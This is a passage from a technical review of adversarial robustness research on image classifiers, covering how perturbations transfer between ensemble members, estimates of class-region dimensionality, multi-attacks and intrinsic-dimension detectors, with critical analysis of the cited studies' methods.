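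This is the best available comparison between alignment and fragility. The LOTOS networks were individually easier to fool than networks with only the sensitivity limit, but perturbations transferred less often between them, and their ensembles were more robust to outside attacks. With three ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, accuracy under attacks from separately trained networks was 30.3% for an ordinary ensemble, 35.2% with the limit alone and 36.3% with LOTOS. Accuracy without an attack was 94.7% with the limit alone and 94.6% with LOTOS.

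The effect was larger in a separate test that varied the size of the ensemble. Accuracy under attack was as follows:

| Training | One network | Three networks | Nine networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.1% | 16.4% | 17.0% |
| Sensitivity limit | 26.2% | 26.4% | 27.5% |
| LOTOS | – | 32.2% | 45.1% |

Adding more ordinary networks hardly helped, presumably because the attacks that fooled one fooled most of the others. With LOTOS, each extra network made the attacker's task harder. But the attacks came from ordinary networks and networks with only the sensitivity limit, so an attacker who trained substitutes with LOTOS might succeed more often.

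Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues also tested the method from *TRS* with its default settings. Ensembles trained this way had 30.8% accuracy under attack, about the same as the ordinary ensemble in their main test. Adding the sensitivity limit raised this to 35.9%, and adding LOTOS raised it to 41.5%. Ensembles with adversarial training reached 60.1% without LOTOS, which added 1.6 points. The experiments link transfer to the alignment of sensitive directions, but not to a measured number of dimensions, because they didn't count orthogonal adversarial directions.

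### Giving each model a separate part of the input

Hooda and colleagues removed the alignment completely by giving the four networks of their D4 detector different frequencies. They attacked D4 by trying to make it label images from a diffusion model as real. They used adversarial training for both D4 and their main single-network baseline.

The strongest attack, SurFree, succeeded on 28% of 100 images against D4. Against each of the four baseline detectors, at least one attack succeeded on more than 90%. SurFree succeeded on 93% against the single network that received all the frequencies. The attacker could make 50,000 queries per image with an ℓ2 budget of 10.

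These attacks targeted the detector directly and used its answers, so they don't measure transfer from another model. The researchers didn't count D4's adversarial directions. They calculated that it should have a quarter as many as one of its networks, and took the lower success rates as support. Fewer directions could make a search by trial and error harder, but the results varied by attack. Compared with the single network, the success rate against D4 fell from 53% to 2% for one attack and from 51% to 0% for another, but rose from 6% to 8% for a third.

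Splitting the frequencies also lowered average precision, which measures how well a detector ranks fakes above real images, from 98% to 93% without an attack. The voting rule can also make it harder to pass a fake off as real, even if no boundary has moved, because an ensemble that needs only one vote for "fake" labels more images fake.

In an additional test on CIFAR-10, where the attacker had full access to the networks, the split ensemble kept 59.8% accuracy under an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255, while the single network kept 1.7%. The ensemble's accuracy fell to 1.2% at 4/255 and to zero at 8/255, so an attacker with a normal budget could still fool it. The single network was also weak for an adversarially trained network, which makes the ensemble's advantage at 1/255 harder to interpret. Hooda and colleagues suspect that object recognition lacks the redundancy across frequencies that makes the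 split work for detecting generated images.

Tramèr and colleagues considered a similar arrangement as a thought experiment in 2017. If two models use separate parts of the input, a perturbation designed to fool only one of them won't fool the other. But the researchers expected attacks computed on a third model that uses the whole input to transfer to both. The D4 experiments don't test this second prediction, since none of the attacks came from a separate full-spectrum detector.

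### Vulnerable models with no transfer

Tramèr and colleagues also used their altered MNIST task, introduced earlier, to show that two models need not share vulnerabilities even when both have access to the whole input. Attacks stopped transferring between a linear and a quadratic classifier once two central pixels had opposite signs in every 3 and equal signs in every 7, a pattern known as XOR.

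The product of the two pixels is negative in every 3 and positive in every 7, but only the quadratic classifier can use this product. Neither pixel is informative alone, so the linear classifier still has to rely on the digit's shape.

Suppose the two pixels in a 3 are 1 and −1. Changing the first to −1 makes the product positive and can fool the quadratic classifier, but gives the linear one almost no evidence for a 7. (The paper describes the attack as flipping the signs of the two pixels, but flipping both would leave the product negative, so the attack must flip only one.) Changing the shape of the digit fools the linear classifier but leaves the product unchanged.

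This case also shows that a gradient can be misleading without any adversarial training. Starting from (1, −1), the product of the two pixel values rises fastest when both move towards zero at the same rate. The product reaches zero when they do, then becomes negative again if they continue in the same direction. A step along the gradient therefore never makes the product positive, although changing either pixel alone can.

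This experiment controls for fragility better than most of the others. The linear classifier can't use the new pattern, so it should be about as easy to fool as before, yet attacks from the quadratic classifier stopped transferring to it. The loss of transfer must therefore come from the change in what the quadratic classifier had learned, rather than from a more robust target.

Tramèr and colleagues didn't count each classifier's adversarial directions or the directions the two shared. But combining the two perturbations fooled both classifiers, so they shared at least one adversarial direction even though transfer had fallen to zero. The example is artificial, with simple classifiers and a pattern that no natural digit contains, and the researchers left open whether any real dataset has the same property.

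## Measurements of the whole region assigned to a class

In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues measured class regions, the sets of all images that a network confidently assigns to one class. They propose that adversarial perturbations exist because these regions fill so much of the input space that every image lies close to all of them. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, they estimated a region's dimension at about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, more than a hundred times the 25 shared directions reported in 2017.

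### Sampling a region and measuring its spread

Salvatore and colleagues find an image in a class's region by starting from random noise, with each pixel value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They repeatedly step in the direction that raises the class's probability fastest, clip the pixel values, and stop when the probability reaches a threshold (0.8 for ImageNet). For CIFAR-10, they collected up to a million images this way and used two methods to estimate the dimension of the collection.

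The participation ratio uses the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_D of the sample's covariance matrix, which are its variances along D orthogonal directions:

PR = (λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²).

Four equal eigenvalues give a ratio of 4. Eigenvalues of 7, 1, 1 and 1 give 100/52, or about 1.9, because most of the variance lies along one direction. Multiplying every distance in the sample by the same factor leaves the ratio unchanged.

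The two-nearest-neighbour method divides each sampled image's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to the nearest. If the points fill a d-dimensional region evenly, the median of this ratio is 2^(1/d), which is 2 on a line, 1.07 in ten dimensions and 1.0002 in 3,000. The method works only if the neighbours are close together, which requires a number of samples that grows exponentially with d. The estimates for CIFAR-10 networks were still rising at a million samples, so they are lower bounds.

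| Network | Input dimensions | Class region, participation ratio | Class region, nearest neighbours | Real images of a class, same two measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | at least 500 | about 10 and 24 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 | about 150 | about 10 and 24 |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | – | about 20 (ratio only) |
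| CLIP | 150,528 | over 135,000 | at least 3,450 | about 20 and 45 |

CLIP's regions belong to captions instead of classes. A string of random letters had as large a region as "a photo of a bedroom".

### How much of the figure comes from the noise

The value of 3,060 is almost exactly what the starting noise would give by itself. For N samples of noise with equal variance in all D dimensions, the measured ratio is about D/(1 + D/N), because chance makes some measured eigenvalues larger than others. A million samples of CIFAR-10-sized noise give 3,063. (The dependence on N is a known problem. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, show that the participation ratio is sensitive to sample size.)

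The searches on a standard network barely moved, so the images they ended on were still noise. This means that the region comes close to nearly every noise image, but that is a finding about distance rather than dimension. If equally short searches had started from plain single-colour images, which vary in only three ways, the ratio would have been about 3.

Strictly speaking, every such region has all 3,072 dimensions, in robust and fragile networks alike. A network's probabilities change continuously with the pixel values, so any image above the threshold can be changed slightly in every direction and stay above it. The set of images that a person would call a cat is also full-dimensional, because faint noise in any direction leaves a cat recognisable. Salvatore and colleagues compare the network's region with a collection of real photographs, which is a much narrower set than everything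 people would recognise.

### The test across 18 networks

If large regions cause adversarial vulnerability, more robust networks should have smaller ones. Salvatore and colleagues tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of networks by their accuracy under attack. The participation ratio fell clearly as robust accuracy rose, although nobody had trained the networks to reduce it. They found the same trend on ImageNet. In a few of the lowest-dimensional regions of the most robust networks, the sampled images looked like a horse, a dog or a deer.

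The searches on the robust networks started from the same noise and ended with a ratio of about 250, so starting from noise doesn't force the ratio to be high.

They also predicted that smaller regions would be further from a random image, and supported this with a simple model. It treats a class region as a filled d-dimensional ellipsoid, centred at a random point of the D-dimensional cube of images. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

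(D − d)/6 + (max{0, √(d/6) − R})²,

where R is the root-mean-square of the ellipsoid's semi-axes. The first term is the distance in the D − d directions where the ellipsoid has no width. Each contributes 1/6, the average squared difference between two random values between 0 and 1. The second term is the remaining distance if the ellipsoid isn't wide enough in its own d directions.

For a very wide ellipsoid with d = 3,060, the squared distance is 2, so the distance is 1.4. With d = 10, the squared distance is 510 and the distance is 22.6. The region's width matters as much as its dimension. For a ball with all 3,072 dimensions and a radius of 1, the expected squared distance would be about 468, nearly as large as for a region with almost no dimensions. The participation ratio doesn't reflect this difference because it doesn't depend on size.

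The measured squared distances ranged from near zero for the highest-dimensional regions to about 600 for the lowest-dimensional ones, which is above the model's maximum of D/6, or 512. Part of the excess may come from the search, which finds a point in the region but not necessarily the nearest one.

The distance and the participation ratio also come from the same searches, so their correlation is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. A short search leaves the noise nearly intact, which gives a high ratio. A long search adds large changes that follow the network's gradients, and if those changes resemble one another, the ratio falls. The two predictions may therefore partly reflect the same measurement. Sampling a region evenly, or from several kinds of starting image, would separate them.

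These distances also don't measure how much perturbation it takes to fool a network. A squared distance of 600 is a length of about 24, and Salvatore and colleagues found that distances from real photographs were only slightly shorter than those from noise. Yet one of the most robust networks still fails on 29% of images under attacks with the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, which allows an ℓ2 length of at most 1.74. An attacker only has to push an image into any wrong class, with any confidence, while the searches aimed for high confidence in one particular class.

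The comparison across networks also shows only a correlation. The 18 networks differ in architecture and training as well as in robustness, and no experiment has yet changed only the dimension of the regions.

### Random cuts through the input space

In an earlier method, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022, *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*) started from a training image of another class instead of noise. They picked a few random directions and searched for an image of the target class by moving only in those directions. They then increased the number of directions until the search reliably reached a probability of 50% for the target class. If this takes d* directions in a D-dimensional input space, the region has an effective dimension of about D − d*, as a flat subspace would.

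For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, every class region had more than 3,000 dimensions, so fewer than 72 random directions were enough to reach any of them. This agrees with the 2026 figure and doesn't depend on the spread of a sample. However, the search had no perturbation budget, so the result depends on how far from the image the search could go.

In contrast, Fort and colleagues found that networks with higher-dimensional regions were more robust to random noise, blur and other corruptions. Both trends can be true, because the 2022 comparison used networks without adversarial training and didn't test them against adversarial attacks. Still, a smaller region evidently isn't a sign of robustness in general, because networks trained on randomly shuffled labels also had smaller regions, and these networks can't classify new images.

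The papers also give different participation ratios for real images in a CIFAR-10 class. Fort and colleagues report about 260, and the 2026 paper reports about 10. The higher value conflicts with Fort and colleagues' own finding that about 98 directions explain 90% of the variance, which would limit the ratio to about 121.

### Why 25 and 3,060 are compatible

A linear classifier can have both numbers at once. Suppose its flat boundary runs through the middle of the cube of CIFAR-10-sized images, so that each of its two class regions is half the cube. In every direction but one, points spread evenly over one half vary as much as points spread evenly over the whole cube, so the participation ratio is about 3,071.

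Now take an image at a distance of 0.2 from the boundary. With an ℓ2 budget of 1 it has 25 orthogonal adversarial directions, and with a budget below 0.2 it has none, but the class region is the same in both cases. The adversarial dimension k measures how far a budget reaches past the boundary from one image, while the participation ratio measures how evenly a region extends over the whole input space. (The published 25 also comes from MNIST, where no count can exceed 784.)

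We should also expect any accurate classifier to have large class regions. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) points out that the regions of m classes divide up the whole cube, so their average volume is 1/m. With ten classes, the average region contains a tenth of all possible images, and nearly all of these are noise. The part of each region where the classifier is confident may be much smaller.

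### One perturbation for a hundred images

Fort (2023), in *Multi-attacks*, studied how many class regions surround an image. He gave each image in a batch a random target label out of 1,000, then used gradient descent to find a single perturbation that would make an ImageNet ResNet-50 assign every image its target label. This worked for every image in batches of up to about 160. A universal perturbation also works on many images, but in a multi-attack the attacker chooses a separate label for each one.

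Fort estimates the number of regions by assuming that a perturbation which lands in some confident region on every image produces each image's chosen label with probability 1/C, where C is the number of classes. For n images, it produces all the chosen labels with probability 1/Cⁿ, so about Cⁿ regions must be within reach of each image for one perturbation to succeed. With C = 1,000 and n = 100, that is 10³⁰⁰ regions. Fort gives the result as 10 to a power on the order of 100, and argues that no defence can cover so many regions by adding examples of them to the training data.

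The experiment doesn't require that many regions. Suppose there are two classes, each of n images lies a distance δ from a flat boundary, and the n gradients are mutually orthogonal. Summing n steps of length δ, one towards each image's boundary, gives a perturbation of length δ√n that brings every image to its boundary. A slightly longer perturbation flips all the labels, and if some steps are left out or reversed, the corresponding images keep their labels. Every combination of labels is therefore possible, although each image has only two regions near it. For 100 images, Fort's formula would give 2¹⁰⁰ regions, or about 10³⁰.

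In this example, a budget of ε is enough for about (ε/δ)² images. The same formula gives the number of orthogonal directions that fool the model at one of those images. A multi-attack may therefore show that a network's gradients differ from image to image, rather than that the surrounding space is finely divided.

Fort notes that the perturbations were also large, with ℓ∞ norms well above the usual 8/255, though the norms shrank as image resolution rose. Random noise images were as easy to attack together as real ones, which suggests that the effect depends little on the images being photographs.

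### Directions that change nothing

Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Contrasting Adversarial Perturbations*, counted the directions of input change that leave a network's output exactly unchanged. If the first layer is linear and has n inputs and m independent outputs, with n > m, then input changes within a space of n − m dimensions have no effect on that layer's output or on any later layer. For example, if a layer has three pixels as input and one output that weights them (2, 2, 1), changes of any size along (1, −1, 0) or (1, 1, −4) leave the output unchanged. Later layers can make the network insensitive to further perturbations, some of which depend on the image.

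Many convolutional networks have no harmless subspace of this kind, because their first layer has more outputs than inputs. Chen and colleagues varied the spacing of the first layer's filters to get fewer outputs, and the dimension of the harmless subspace matched n − m. When a layer had no harmless direction, they looked for the least harmful one. On a ResNet-50, the largest such perturbation they tested changed the outputs by about 0.01 on average, compared with 5.0 for random noise.

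The numbers of harmless and adversarial dimensions don't add up to the number of pixels. A linear loss on 784 pixels has 783 harmless dimensions and can still have 44 orthogonal adversarial directions, because each of those 44 is mostly a harmless perturbation with a small component along the gradient. Chen and colleagues also point out that adding any harmless perturbation to an adversarial one leaves its effect unchanged, so a perturbation's length alone is a poor predictor of its effect.

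### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, estimated a dimension around each adversarial image from the distances to its neighbours. In a d-dimensional space, doubling the radius of a ball multiplies the number of points in it by 2^d, so the growth in the number of neighbours reveals d. With distances r₁ to r_k to the k nearest neighbours, the estimate is

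−1 / (average of ln(rᵢ/r_k)).

Neighbours at distances of 1, 2 and 4 give an estimated local dimension of 1.4, while distances of 8, 9 and 10 give 9.1. Ma and colleagues measured distances between images' activations in each layer, using the nearest 20 or 30 neighbours from a batch of 100 normal images. Adversarial images had higher estimates than normal or noisy ones, especially in deep layers. A detector that used these estimates ranked images from a strong attack on CIFAR-10 as more likely to be adversarial than other images 98.9% of the time.

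The neighbours are all normal images, so the estimate depends on the distances from the perturbed image to the normal data. It therefore doesn't measure the dimension of the adversarial region, although Ma and colleagues interpret the higher values that way. All members of a cluster are at similar distances from a point outside it, as in the second example, so the estimate is high whatever the region around that point is like.

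*On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces* (Lu, Chen and Yu, 2018) reports that the detector often fails against attacks that push images further past the boundary. On CIFAR-10, its detection rate for one attack fell from 89% to 40% as the attack's confidence setting rose, even though the detector was trained on the same attack at the same setting.

The detector also did badly on perturbations made on another network. In the clearest case, on MNIST, it caught only 31% of the perturbed images, although the target network classified fewer than 2% of them correctly. On CIFAR-10 it caught at most 23%, but this is weaker evidence because the target network still classified at least 69% of those images correctly.

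### Comparing two models' regions

None of these studies measures how much one network's class region overlaps another's. Salvatore and colleagues compare the sizes of 18 networks' regions, not their positions. Fort and colleagues also compare sizes, and found that two separately trained ResNets had regions of similar dimension.

Their experiment with ensembles comes closest to measuring how much the regions of different networks overlap. They averaged the probabilities of several independently trained networks and found that the number of random directions needed to reach a class grew roughly in proportion to the number of networks, at least for small ensembles. If all the networks had the same regions, the number wouldn't grow. The result suggests that the regions are oriented almost at random relative to one another. The experiment doesn't strictly measure overlap, because two networks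 can average 50% when one is certain of the class and the other rules it out. Fort likewise found that larger ensembles reduced the number of images he could attack at once, but he didn't test the perturbations on networks outside the ensemble.

Chen and colleagues compared two networks' harmless perturbations and found that those of one network substantially changed the other's outputs. They describe perturbations harmless to both networks as rare. But if each network has 2,072 harmless dimensions out of 3,072, the two must share at least 1,072. A perturbation picked from one network's harmless subspace will almost never lie in the shared part, however large that part is, unless the two subspaces coincide. Similarly, two models can share many adversarial directions that an attacker with access to only one of them won't find.

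We can therefore infer little about transfer from the fact that a class region is large. Two linear classifiers that each split the cube in half have regions of about 3,071 dimensions, whatever the angle between their boundaries. If the boundaries coincide, every attack on one classifier also fools the other. If they are at right angles, the two "cat" regions still share a quarter of the cube, but a step along one classifier's gradient leaves the other's score unchanged. A region that comes close to most images makes a network easier to fool, so an attack made on another network needs less alignment with its gradient. The amount of alignment depends on where the two networks' boundaries lie near the image, which the dimension of a region doesn't measure.
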